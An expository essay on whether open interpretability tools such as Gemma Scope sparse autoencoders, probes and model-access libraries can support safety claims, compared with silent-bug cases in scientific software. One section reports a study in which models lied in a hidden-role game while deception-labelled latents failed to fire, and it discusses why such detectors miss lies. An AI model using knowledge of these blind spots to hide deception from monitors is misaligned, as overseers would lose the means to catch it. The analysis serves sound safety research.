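# The reliability of open interpretability tools and the safety claims that rest on them

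## What the released tools are and how a safety claim comes to depend on them

Interpretability is the study of the numbers an AI model computes between its input text and its output text, and how those numbers relate to its behaviour. Much of the interest in it comes from safety. A model that lies can write a plausible answer, so researchers would like a way to detect the lie other than reading the answer. Most of them use tools that other groups have released and run their own experiments with them. An artifact is anything released for others to build on, whether trained weights, code, a dataset of labels or an evaluation task. A downstream claim is a published conclusion whose truth depends on an artifact that the claim's authors did not build.

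### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,304 entries. Most interpretability work studies the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. A single entry may not mean anything on its own. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes the working assumption, known as the superposition hypothesis, that an activation can represent more concepts than it has entries. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, and only a few concepts are active at a time.

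A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small network meant to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, turns the n numbers of x into M numbers, where M is far larger than n (for Gemma 2 2B, M ranges from about 16,000 to about a million). The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its column of W_dec, then adds the results and the offset b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂. A latent is one column of W_dec together with the number that scales it.

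Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their SAEs to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second charges a price λ for every latent that is not zero. Their σ, JumpReLU, zeroes any value below a threshold learned separately for each latent; the TopK alternative keeps the K largest values. Nothing in L refers to meaning. The hope is that an SAE restricted to a few latents per token will settle on ones that match real concepts, and somebody has to check afterwards whether it did.

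Training SAEs on this scale takes a lot of computation and storage, which is why so many people use the same few suites. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and over 2,000 counting the variants with different sparsity. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and selected layers of the 27B version, and it took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out on 19 December 2025 and covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the base and chat models. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The suite also contains transcoders, which predict the output of a layer's feed-forward block from its input. According to Google DeepMind's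 *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but still hopes that others will find the release useful.

One of the four figures usually used to describe an SAE's quality is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Gemma Scope 2 comes in "small" (L0 of 10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "big" (90–150) versions.

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and papers compute it in ways that are not equivalent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports its complement, the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation. *Llama Scope* (He and colleagues) divides by the squared length of x without first subtracting the average. If the average activation had a squared length nine times the variance, an SAE that output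 that average for every token would capture none of the variation, but its variance explained would be 0 by the Gemma Scope 2 method and about 0.9 by the Llama Scope one. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error, which ignores any constant offset, so the figure would not change if a loader dropped b_dec.

Reconstruction loss is the model's next-token prediction loss when x̂ replaces x inside it, though some papers use the same phrase for the squared error. It can be reported as the increase over the intact model's loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses "loss recovered", a scale on which replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%. With invented but reasonable numbers, if the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 2.7 with the SAE and 12.5 with zeros,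 the increase is 0.2 and the loss recovered is 98%, which sounds better.

The last figure is the share of dead latents, those that never fire on the evaluation text. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) also tracks latents that fire too often to be interpretable. Both Gemma Scope papers note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

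### Probes, steering vectors and the software around them

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive passages and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high for activations x from the deceptive ones. The released artifact is little more than w and b, plus the corresponding model, layer, token position and threshold. Probes can also take latents as input. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes sparse probing, in which a logistic regression may use only k latents to classify text by, for example, language or profession. High accuracy at small k suggests that the concept corresponds to a few latents.

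A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, so that x becomes x + αv for some strength α. A column of W_dec can serve as one. If α is too small or has the wrong sign, the model does not behave as hoped, which looks the same as a genuine negative result. A related technique caps the activation along a direction. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration, built with Anthropic and hosted on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, in which users compare an ordinary Llama 70B with one capped along an "Assistant Axis".

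A model-access library is software for reading and altering a model's activations. TransformerLens long did this by reimplementing each model in its own code, which gave researchers one consistent interface but allowed small differences from the original. NNsight wraps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, and inherits its inconsistent naming. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a standard interface to NNsight. TransformerLens also switched to wrapping in version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. A change in Hugging Face's code can affect every experiment built on a wrapper, and *nnterp* reports one change that caused silent bugs in many of them.

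An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on test tasks, scores the answers and reports the results. It has to format each question, extract an answer from free text and decide whether that answer counts as correct. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect are well-known examples. *SAEBench* (2025) is a comparable test suite for SAEs.

### One claim, link by link

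A silent defect is an error that raises no exception or warning and produces plausible but wrong output. Finding one usually requires a test oracle, an independent source of correct answers to check the program against. Access libraries have a good oracle in the original model, and the new TransformerLens test suite compares each wrapped model's outputs with those of the Hugging Face original. For SAEs and for methods that trace a model's internal algorithm, researchers have had to build oracles. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, though nobody has a corresponding list of true features for Gemma. *InterpBench* (2024) supplies transformers that implement a known circuit.

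One example is the claim that latent 6442, labeled "deception and manipulation" in a Gemma Scope dictionary, shows that the model represents deception.

A safety claim depends first on which model weights were used. Base and chat versions of a model have activations of the same size, so an SAE built for one runs on the other without an error. The mismatch may do little damage. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base Gemma 2 9B raised the chat model's prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did. The gap was larger for variance unexplained, and they speculate that chat training adds some new features with little effect on the next token. If so, using the wrong SAE could barely change the average figures and still miss the concept under study.

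TransformerLens, an access library, used to fold and centre a model's weights by default on loading, but the loading method recommended in version 3 keeps them raw. These transformations are meant to preserve the model's predictions, so the text it generates looks fine, but they can change its intermediate activations. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a widely used library for training and loading SAEs, warns that the old default "may break your SAE". Reported results therefore need to include the library versions used. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists TransformerLens 2.16.1, Transformers 4.57.3 and two different releases of SAELens.

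Then the researcher picks a layer and a position. Gemma Scope's layer 0 is the first block after the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. The list of hidden states described in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* starts with the embedding as entry 0, so entry 12 is the output of layer 11, and the SAE for layer 12 needs entry 13. Each layer only adds to a running total, so neighbouring activations should be similar enough that the wrong entry still gives believable latents. Position also matters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared reading the last token with averaging over all tokens, and only reading the last token cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines.

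The SAE loader will not catch any of this. An SAE in SAELens accepts any tensor of the right size, and the documentation's example encodes random numbers. Loading can also introduce errors. He et al. trained on rescaled activations, then rescaled the SAE's weights to compensate and converted TopK into JumpReLU by adding a threshold. If the weight rescaling is skipped or done twice, the latents are wrong but still look like ordinary numbers. Where the loader lacks support, people choose files by hand, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did for Gemma Scope's transcoders, with one path per layer. A mistake in one of these paths can point to a different valid file.

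A training bug in the dictionary could leave a latent mixing several concepts while the averages over all latents still look acceptable. Indices can also cause confusion, because every dictionary of 16,384 latents has a latent numbered 6442, and it stands for something different in each.

A language model writes the label. McDougall and colleagues show the model passages where the latent fires and passages where it does not, and ask for an explanation. They then test whether a model given only that explanation can pick out the passages where the latent fires. Neuronpedia's dashboards cover more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 latents, so no human will read most of the labels. A silent error in the labels might be a table shifted by one row, or "deception" attached to a latent that responds to the word "betrayed" in novels.

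A safety claim also depends on the test data and the scoring code. If the deceptive prompts are all longer than the honest ones, a latent that tracks length will appear to detect deception. A script that averages over every token may include the start-of-text token. Gemma Scope's training excluded that token, so the SAE's output there is unreliable. *SAEBench* masks the special tokens for this reason. Without the mask, a script can show a latent as active on every prompt.

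Published papers often depend on several such chains at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists transcoders from four outside sources, models from three families, and half a dozen datasets.

### Which failures belong to the artifact

Suppose latent 6442 stays at zero while the model lies. Four different things could have happened.

The code used to train, label or score the SAE may have a bug, in which case the developers need to fix it and release the artifact again. If the artifact is sound but somebody loaded or converted it incorrectly, for example with centred activations or the neighbouring layer, only the affected experiments need rerunning. The artifact may also be sound and correctly loaded but used outside the conditions it was made for. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* tests one such use, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation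 Labels Generalize* tests public Gemma Scope 2 labels on other languages, scripts and rewordings. In such cases, the user needs either evidence that the artifact works under the new conditions or a new artifact.

Finally, the method can fail even if everyone implements it correctly. Perhaps the model has no single direction for deception, or it has one but the training objective doesn't reward an SAE for learning it. Patching the tool would not fix either problem. Unlike wrong code, wrong loading and use outside the intended conditions, a failed method is not an artifact defect. Counting it as one would make the tools look buggier, and the ideas behind them sounder, than they are.

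These can be hard to tell apart from published results alone. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a hidden-role game in which the way to win is to lie about one's faction, and every model lied at least once. When they examined Gemma Scope latents during the lies, latent 6442 and others with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most examples, and only one for "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. They conclude that either the automatic labels are inaccurate or current SAEs do not capture strategic deception, but an off-by-one error in the layer would also have left the latents inactive.

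Their second experiment is more informative because it included something close to a control. Using a dashboard from the company Goodfire, they turned deception-labelled latents in Llama 3.3 70B up and down, and the model kept lying. Doing the same with a latent labelled for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas. The loading and steering code therefore worked for at least one latent, so a bad label or a failed method is the more likely explanation for the deception result. This does not show that the loading worked for the Gemma Scope readings, which used a different model and dictionary. A simple check would be to run passages on which latent 6442 is known to fire through the same code. If it did not fire on those either, the loading would be at fault.

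## What studies of scientific software found about hidden errors and wrong results

Geologists, geneticists, chemists and brain researchers have shared software for far longer than interpretability researchers, and some of them have looked for hidden errors in it. They compared rival programs, scanned published files, or ran software on data with a known answer. In a few cases, someone traced a single bug to the papers whose results it had corrupted.

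### Nine programs on the same data

When nobody knows the right answer, one way to expose errors is to write the program several times independently and compare the outputs. Scientists seldom do this, because sharing code is much easier. Companies look for oil and gas by recording echoes from rock layers and cleaning up the recordings with a long chain of computations. In the early 1990s, rival companies accidentally created independent versions of the same program by writing their own software for this in secret, often from the same published mathematics. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes running nine of these packages on one dataset.

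A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting. The data went through 14 published algorithms, and Hatton compared the packages' output after each one. Agreement between the packages fell from six significant figures to one. After reading the data from tape, they agreed to within about 0.001%, which is as good as the arithmetic allows. By the fourth comparison, they differed by around 8%. From the sixth to the tenth, where most of the heavy computation happens, they differed by roughly 30–100%, and the difference was about 100% in the result a geologist would look at.

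These figures exclude errors that made some outputs lag others by one or two time samples, the kind of lag an off-by-one mistake in an array index produces. Hatton aligned the outputs before comparing them because the lags would otherwise have exaggerated the differences.

Software faults probably explain most of the disagreement between the packages. Hatton took several discrepancies back to the developers, who found a fault each time, and correcting it made the discrepancy disappear. Hardware accounts for little of the disagreement, since an earlier test had run a single package on different machines and compilers and found agreement to four figures. Most of the disagreement still has no identified cause, but it is hard to see what else would produce it. One package did badly throughout, and several others were each the worst outlier at some point. The errors also followed the structure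 of the data, so they looked like real geological features. Experienced geoscientists from companies outside the study saw the nine outputs as different but equally legitimate pictures of the rock.

Hatton and Roberts reported in *How accurate is scientific software?* that disagreement between outputs grew by about 1% per 4,000 lines of code. This figure measures the size of the disagreement, not the number of bugs, and one early fault could account for a lot of it.

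In a parallel experiment, Hatton counted faults by scanning source code without running it. The scan covered 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C, from 123 packages in regular use. It looked for misuse of the language that is likely to cause trouble eventually, such as reading a variable before its value is set. In Fortran, one function call in seven did not match the function's definition, compared with one in 37 in C. Hatton reports about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran and 8 per 1,000 of C in the conclusion, but a table in the same paper gives one per 205 lines of C, or about 5 per 1,000.

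A fault of this kind may never do any harm. Hatton says "we don't know" whether packages with more of these faults also give worse output, but offers some indirect evidence that they do. In a later paper, *Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton still holds that researchers measure defect density fairly well, but that the effect of defects on results is much harder to measure.

Brain researchers have since repeated the comparison of rival programs. *Erratum* (Bowring, Maumet and Nichols, 2020) corrects an earlier study in which the three researchers reanalysed three published studies in each of the three main brain-imaging packages and found that the choice of package can influence the final result. The packages deliberately use somewhat different statistical methods, so a disagreement between them need not mean that any of them has a bug.

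### Gene names that turned into dates

Many geneticists keep lists of genes in Excel. By default, Excel converts some gene names to dates without warning, so SEPT2 becomes 2 September and MARCH1 becomes 1 March. Researchers reported the problem in 2004.

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) used scripts to search the supplementary files of 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 for gene names that had been turned into dates. Among 35,175 Excel files, the scripts found 7,467 gene lists, attached to 3,597 papers. The researchers then checked every suspicious file by hand. They found at least one corrupted name in 704 of the papers (19.6%), and an average of about 24 in each affected file. Of the 987 affected files, 166 contained nothing else, such as a database number, that would let a reader work out which gene a date had replaced.

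A follow-up, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), checked 11,117 papers with gene lists from 2014 to 2020 and confirmed errors in 3,436, or 30.9%. The yearly figure moved between 28% and 33% with no clear trend, even though the earlier paper had received a good deal of attention.

Part of the rise from 19.6% to 30.9% comes from a better scanner. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so a gene name that has been converted to a date can become a five-digit number if someone reformats the column. The 2016 scripts did not check for those numbers. Abeysooriya and colleagues suggest that this error is common enough to explain the discrepancy, but it made up only 15.7% of the affected files they classified. Without that share, the 30.9% would fall to about 26%. The rest of the rise probably comes from the choice of journals, which they also mention,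 since the later study drew on hundreds of journals and the earlier one on 18. A much smaller check in *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names from June 2022, though that is a share of files, while 19.6% and 30.9% are shares of papers.

Whether a spreadsheet program converts a gene name also depends on the program and the computer's language setting. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged, while LibreOffice was among the programs that converted them. Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues found that Google Sheets converted gene names and LibreOffice did not. AGO2 is left unchanged in English but can be converted to the second of August in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese.

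Neither study measured how many conclusions the errors changed. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the errors changed hardly any, and reply that the errors are a symptom of a wider problem with spreadsheets. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many conclusions changed. Researchers often export a supplementary list after finishing their analysis, in which case errors in the list don't affect their own findings but can mislead anyone who downloads it and builds on it.

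### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Because neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, researchers often look for clusters. They keep every voxel that passes a threshold, then test whether the remaining clusters are bigger than noise would produce. The software calculates how big a cluster must be to count. If it does so correctly, only 5% of studies with no real effect will report a cluster.

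Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, measured how often standard brain-imaging software finds effects that aren't there. They took public scans of healthy people lying at rest, put the people into random groups and analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task. Any effect the software found was therefore counted as a false positive. They ran 3 million of these analyses with the three main packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. Tests of single voxels were, if anything, too cautious, but tests of clusters were not valid, with false-positive rates of up to 70%.

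The main reason was an assumption all three packages shared. They took the correlation between the noise in two voxels at distance r to be

f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

where b sets how smooth the noise is. This function drops to almost nothing at larger distances. In real scans the correlation drops quickly at first and then lingers, so noise alone makes larger clusters than the formula predicts. The formula was wrong for brains, and no amount of debugging would have helped. AFNI's developers later added an option with a longer tail,

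h(r) = a·exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a)·exp(−r / c)

with a, b and c fitted to each person's scan.

AFNI's program 3dClustSim also contained a bug for 15 years. The program finds the cluster size threshold by generating random noise, smoothing it, rescaling it to a variance of 1 and measuring the clusters that form. An earlier preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), explains that smoothing weakened the noise near the edges of the volume, which made the rescaling inaccurate and clusters near the edges less likely. The thresholds were therefore too low. In one example, fixing the bug raised the minimum cluster size by 15%.

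*FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured the bug's effect by running 1,000 simulated group comparisons under each of several settings with both the buggy and the fixed version. Cox and his colleagues maintain AFNI and have a stake in the result, but this is the right experiment. The bug added at most about 3 to 5 percentage points to the false positive rate with the looser voxel threshold of p = 0.01, and at most 1 or 2 with p = 0.001. By their summary of the 2016 results, most tests in all the packages gave 15–40% false positives at the looser threshold and 5–15% at the stricter one. So at p = 0.01, the bad assumption raised the false positive rate far more than the bug did. Some commentators nevertheless wrote that a software bug had invalidated 15 years of research.

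AFNI's developers had fixed the bug in May 2015, after Eklund and colleagues reported it by email. The public change log classed the fix as "MINOR" and described it as eliminating edge effects. A user could read that entry without realising that published thresholds had been too low.

Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015), a blog post, reports an apparent rise in papers whose researchers did most of the analysis in FSL or SPM and then switched to AFNI's tool for this one step. The post suggests that they switched because the tool gave "better results". Nobody seems to have tested that explanation, but it is plausible. If researchers choose tools partly by whether they produce a publishable result, a bug that produces false positives will attract users. The post adds that if a paper doesn't give its software version, nobody can tell whether the bug affected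 it.

The developers objected to how the 2016 paper presented its findings. In a letter to the journal titled *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) complained that 70% was the maximum over a huge number of simulations. By the same standard, they wrote, the method Eklund and colleagues recommended, which builds its thresholds by reshuffling the data, reached 40%. Their complaint seems fair, and a median would have been more informative. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) replied on behalf of SPM that cluster tests fail only with a loose voxel threshold, and that this was already well known. Not everyone can have known it, because FSL's default was p = 0.01, while SPM's was 0.001. According to the 2015 preprint, about 65% of the FSL studies in one review used p = 0.01, compared with 5%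 of the SPM studies.

The paper's most quoted number was also wrong. It implied that the findings cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, which was roughly the whole fMRI literature. Nichols retracted the figure within weeks and gave a better one in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The factors are the shares of papers that had original data, that corrected for multiple tests, that used clusters, and that had a voxel threshold of 0.01 or looser, each taken from a sample of a few hundred papers. The journal at first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it changed an interpretation and not a fact. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later put the count at about 2,500 out of 23,000.

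Even that number includes every paper that used the bad setting, whether or not its conclusions were wrong. A better analysis would still find the strong effects but might not find the weak ones. Eklund and colleagues write that for most papers it will never be possible to tell whether the conclusions hold, because the researchers did not archive their data. Nichols also estimated that some 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, which is a worse problem than any the software caused.

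Some critics had said that the pretend tasks were unrealistic, so in the 2018 paper Eklund and colleagues tried new ones and got much the same results. But they also found that their scans were not quite free of signal, as the test requires them to be. In data from Oulu in Finland, activity near a large vein lined up with the pretend tasks in many people at once. As a result, even the reshuffling method gave false positives when they tested a single group. These went away only after they cleaned the data with a filter retrained on the Oulu scans.

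### Single errors traced to papers

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute studied proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. In X-ray crystallography, researchers use small differences between paired measurements to determine which of two mirror-image maps of a protein is correct. An in-house program swapped the two columns of measurements, which reversed the sign of every difference, and the group fitted its proteins into the wrong maps. It noticed only in 2006, after another laboratory had published the structure of a related protein that looked quite different. Chang and colleagues retracted five papers. *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* (Soergel, 2015) cites the retraction as one example of output that is wrong "but it still looks like a protein".

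The Willoughby–Hoye scripts had a similar fault, and this time the code had been published for others to use. Chemists work out the structure of a new compound partly by comparing its measured NMR spectrum (its response to radio waves in a magnetic field) with a computed one. The computation covers many possible shapes of the molecule, each with one file for its energy and another for its spectrum. The Python scripts, released in 2014, combined these files into an average spectrum. They relied on the operating system to list the files in a consistent order so that they could be paired correctly, but not every system does this. In 2019 Bhandari Neupane and colleagues at the University of Hawaii reported that the same input gave different spectra on different computers, a problem that can be fixed by sorting the list of files.

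Soergel gives another example, which involves no user's code. BLOSUM62 is a table of numbers that biologists use to judge how similar two protein sequences are. Its creators computed it once, miscalculating some entries, and practically everyone used the table they released. Nobody noticed the errors for 15 years. Styczynski, Jensen and Rigoutsos reported them in 2008 and found that the wrong table did better in searches than the correct one would have, so no benchmark of search quality could have revealed the mistake.

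These cases show that one wrong line of code can invalidate several papers, but not how often this happens. Chang's error surfaced because another group happened to solve a related structure. Nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed because no other group did comparable work.

### Rerunning other people's notebooks

Data scientists often publish their results with a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output. Pimentel and colleagues made the largest attempt to rerun notebooks, collecting 1,159,166 different ones from GitHub. *Bug Analysis in Jupyter Notebook Projects* (de Santana, Silveira Neto and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 24.11% of the 863,878 attempted runs finished without an error.

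This figure is little help in estimating silent defects, because a crash caused by a missing library is easy to see, and the notebook may well have worked for its author. About 4% of the attempts in Pimentel and colleagues' study reproduced the saved results, or roughly one in six of those that ran to the end. That figure is more relevant, but it still doesn't measure how often results are wrong. A notebook that prints the date or draws random numbers without a fixed seed will fail to match its saved output even if its code is correct, and one with swapped columns will reproduce the same wrong answer.

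### From error rates to wrong results

These figures can't be combined into one estimate of how often scientific software leads people to wrong conclusions, because each has a different denominator. Hatton's fault rate is per line of code, Eklund and colleagues counted simulated analyses, and Pimentel and colleagues counted attempted runs. Even within a single study, the rate depends on the denominator. Ziemann and colleagues' 987 corrupted files are 2.8% of the Excel files they screened, while the 704 papers these belong to are 19.6% of the papers with a gene list. The studies also counted different kinds of problem. A problem could be a suspicious line of code, a false cluster, a corrupted cell or a crash, and only the false cluster is itself a wrong finding.

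Soergel tried to get from one kind of rate to another. The estimate starts with the lines of code and multiplies by the share of lines that a given run executes, the errors per line, the chance that an error meaningfully changes the result, and the chance that the changed result looks plausible. For a medium-sized analysis in biology, this gives

100,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 2

errors per run, from which Soergel concludes that the output is almost certainly wrong. (If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or 86%.) For a short and carefully tested program, it gives

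1,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

or a 5% chance of a wrong result. The plausibility factor is higher in the careful case, because testing weeds out the bugs whose effects look absurd and leaves the ones whose effects don't.

Soergel describes the inputs as educated guesses, but some are better supported than others. Anyone can count the lines in a program and measure how many run. There is some data on errors per line. Soergel cites an industry average of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines and says that even careful teams rarely get below 1 per 1,000. The last two factors are unknown for almost every program, and the answer depends heavily on them. If both were 1% in the biology example instead of 10%, the expected number of errors would be 0.02, and the analysis would almost certainly be fine. The formula is useful for identifying what to measure, but it is very weak evidence that most computed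 results are wrong.

Soergel makes a good case that bugs can do more than add a little noise. A chemist who adds slightly too much of a reagent will usually get a result that is slightly off, but a program that swaps two columns produces a result unrelated to the truth. Some bugs do have small effects. 3dClustSim's error moved the false positive rate by only a few percentage points, and a few corrupted names in a list of thousands leave the others intact. But nobody can tell which kind of bug they have until they find it.

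### What carries over to interpretability tools

The fault rates don't carry over to interpretability tools. Many of the faults Hatton counted were misuses of Fortran and C. Python, the usual language of interpretability research, stops the program when some of them occur, such as reading a variable that has no value yet. More importantly, an SAE consists mostly of trained numbers, which makes BLOSUM62 a closer match than any of the programs. An SAE has very few lines of code to count, and a fault rate per line doesn't measure whether its numbers are right.

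The types of mistake carry over to interpretability tools much better. An output that lags by one sample is the same kind of mistake as reading the wrong entry from a list of hidden states. The mismatched files in the chemistry scripts resemble a table of latent labels shifted down by one row. As the Google Sheets reversal shows, a check made on one version of a library may not hold for the next. This applies to checks of TransformerLens made before it changed its recommended loading method. Defaults matter here, as they did in FSL, because most users never change them.

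The fMRI case is probably the most useful precedent, because a bug and a bad assumption both contributed to the same false positive rate. Cox and colleagues separated their effects by running the old and new versions of the software on the same data. Running an interpretability pipeline on the same data before and after fixing a loading error would likewise show how much of a result, such as DeLeeuw and colleagues' silent deception latents, came from the error.

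Interpretability researchers could also adapt the test on scans with no effect to find. They could take only honest passages, split them at random into two groups, and count how often their pipeline reports a deception signal that separates the groups. This would catch a pipeline that reports false positives too often, but not a latent that never fires when it should. As with the Oulu vein, the passages may also differ in ways nobody intended.

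Comparing independent versions is harder. It works for model-access libraries, because any two of them should produce the same activations. But two groups who train an SAE on the same model can get different latents without either making a mistake, so a disagreement between them would be as ambiguous as the differences Bowring and colleagues found between brain-imaging packages.

Interpretability researchers have one large advantage over the people who ran those 2,500 fMRI studies. The models and dictionaries are public, so anyone with a suitable computer can repeat an experiment if the paper records which versions, layer and settings it used. But like AFNI's users, many of these researchers depend on the same few artifacts. Agreement among ten papers that use the same faulty dictionary is much weaker confirmation than it looks.

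Software engineers have paid more attention to machine-learning code than to scientific code. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 151 collections of real software bugs and found 14 on machine learning, three on scientific computing and one on notebooks.

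## What issue trackers show about silent bugs in machine-learning libraries

Interpretability tools are built on general machine-learning libraries. Most use PyTorch for their arithmetic, and Hugging Face's Transformers library defines most of the open models that people study. An error in either library can alter the activations read by every tool that depends on it. Both projects have public issue trackers on GitHub, and software engineers have studied such trackers to learn what goes wrong.

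### How an issue-mining study works

Researchers first choose repositories, usually popular ones with busy trackers. For *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose five widely used programs for running trained language models quickly. They collected 2,488 closed issues labelled "bug", since a closed issue usually includes an explanation and a fix. They read a random sample of 958 by hand and were left with 929 bugs.

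Other studies discard far more issues. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied only bugs that make PyTorch's compiler, which turns a model into faster code, produce wrong output. Of 2,542 issues that mentioned the compiler, they removed 581 feature requests and calls for help, 379 about something else, and 1,329 with another symptom, such as a crash. They also removed 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 without a clear cause, leaving 116.

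To decide whether a report describes a real bug, the researchers usually rely on a developer who acknowledged the fault, somebody who reproduced it, or a code change that fixed it, rather than on their own judgment. They discard reports from users who misread the documentation or called the library incorrectly, so these studies can't show how often people make mistakes when loading or using an artifact that is itself correct.

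Two or more people then label each bug's symptom and cause. To check that the labels don't depend on who assigns them, they calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Liu and colleagues got 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes.

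Agreement between labellers can depend on when it is measured. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, had two students label posts about bugs in AI agents, and measured agreement at intervals, discussing disagreements each time. Agreement was slight at first and reached 0.93–1.00 by the end. The final figure shows that the two students had learned to label alike, but people who hadn't joined those discussions might agree less when working from the same written definitions.

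### Silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, studied Keras, the high-level interface to Google's TensorFlow library. They collected 1,168 closed bug reports, and three of them independently voted on whether each report described a real, reproducible, silent bug that was later fixed. All three voted no on 1,032 reports and yes on 57. Two voted yes on 38 reports, and only one voted yes on the other 41.

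Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every issue deserves a no, as it did here. Any two voters agreed on about 95.5% of the issues on average, but they would have agreed on about 84.9% by chance. The formula gives (0.955 − 0.849) / (1 − 0.849), or about 0.70, close to the 0.705 in the paper. After discussion, the researchers kept 26 of the issues with two votes and none of those with one. They later dropped six more, mostly duplicates and user mistakes, which left 77 bugs.

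They counted a bug as silent if it did not stop the program, whether by crashing it, hanging it or making it fail. The evidence was usually a short notebook attached to the issue, in which a user or developer had reproduced the fault, along with a sign that the fault was gone in a later version. This definition is looser than wrong but plausible output, as some of the seven categories show:

| Category | Bugs | Example |
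|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The average loss is wrong when the last batch of data is smaller than the rest |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | Training keeps changing the weights after the user sets the learning rate to zero |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | A progress bar floods the screen with "=" signs |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after saving and reloading a model |
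| Wrong resulting shape | 6 | Keras reports the wrong output shape for a custom layer |
| Performance degradation | 4 | Repeated evaluation uses more and more memory |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3 | Wrapping one model inside another creates duplicate layers |

The averaging bug produced wrong results that looked plausible. Keras averaged the batch losses without weighting them by batch size. If a batch of two examples had a mean loss of 10 and a final batch of one had a loss of 9, Keras reported (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5, but the mean over the three examples is (2 × 10 + 9) / 3, or about 9.67. A script that averages an SAE's reconstruction loss batch by batch can have the same bug.

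Tambon and colleagues also rated each bug's impact from 1 to 4. Level 1 affects only the display, level 2 the information a user gets about the model, level 3 how the model operates, and level 4 its results. Thirteen of the wrong-calculation bugs and six of the save-or-reload bugs were rated level 4.

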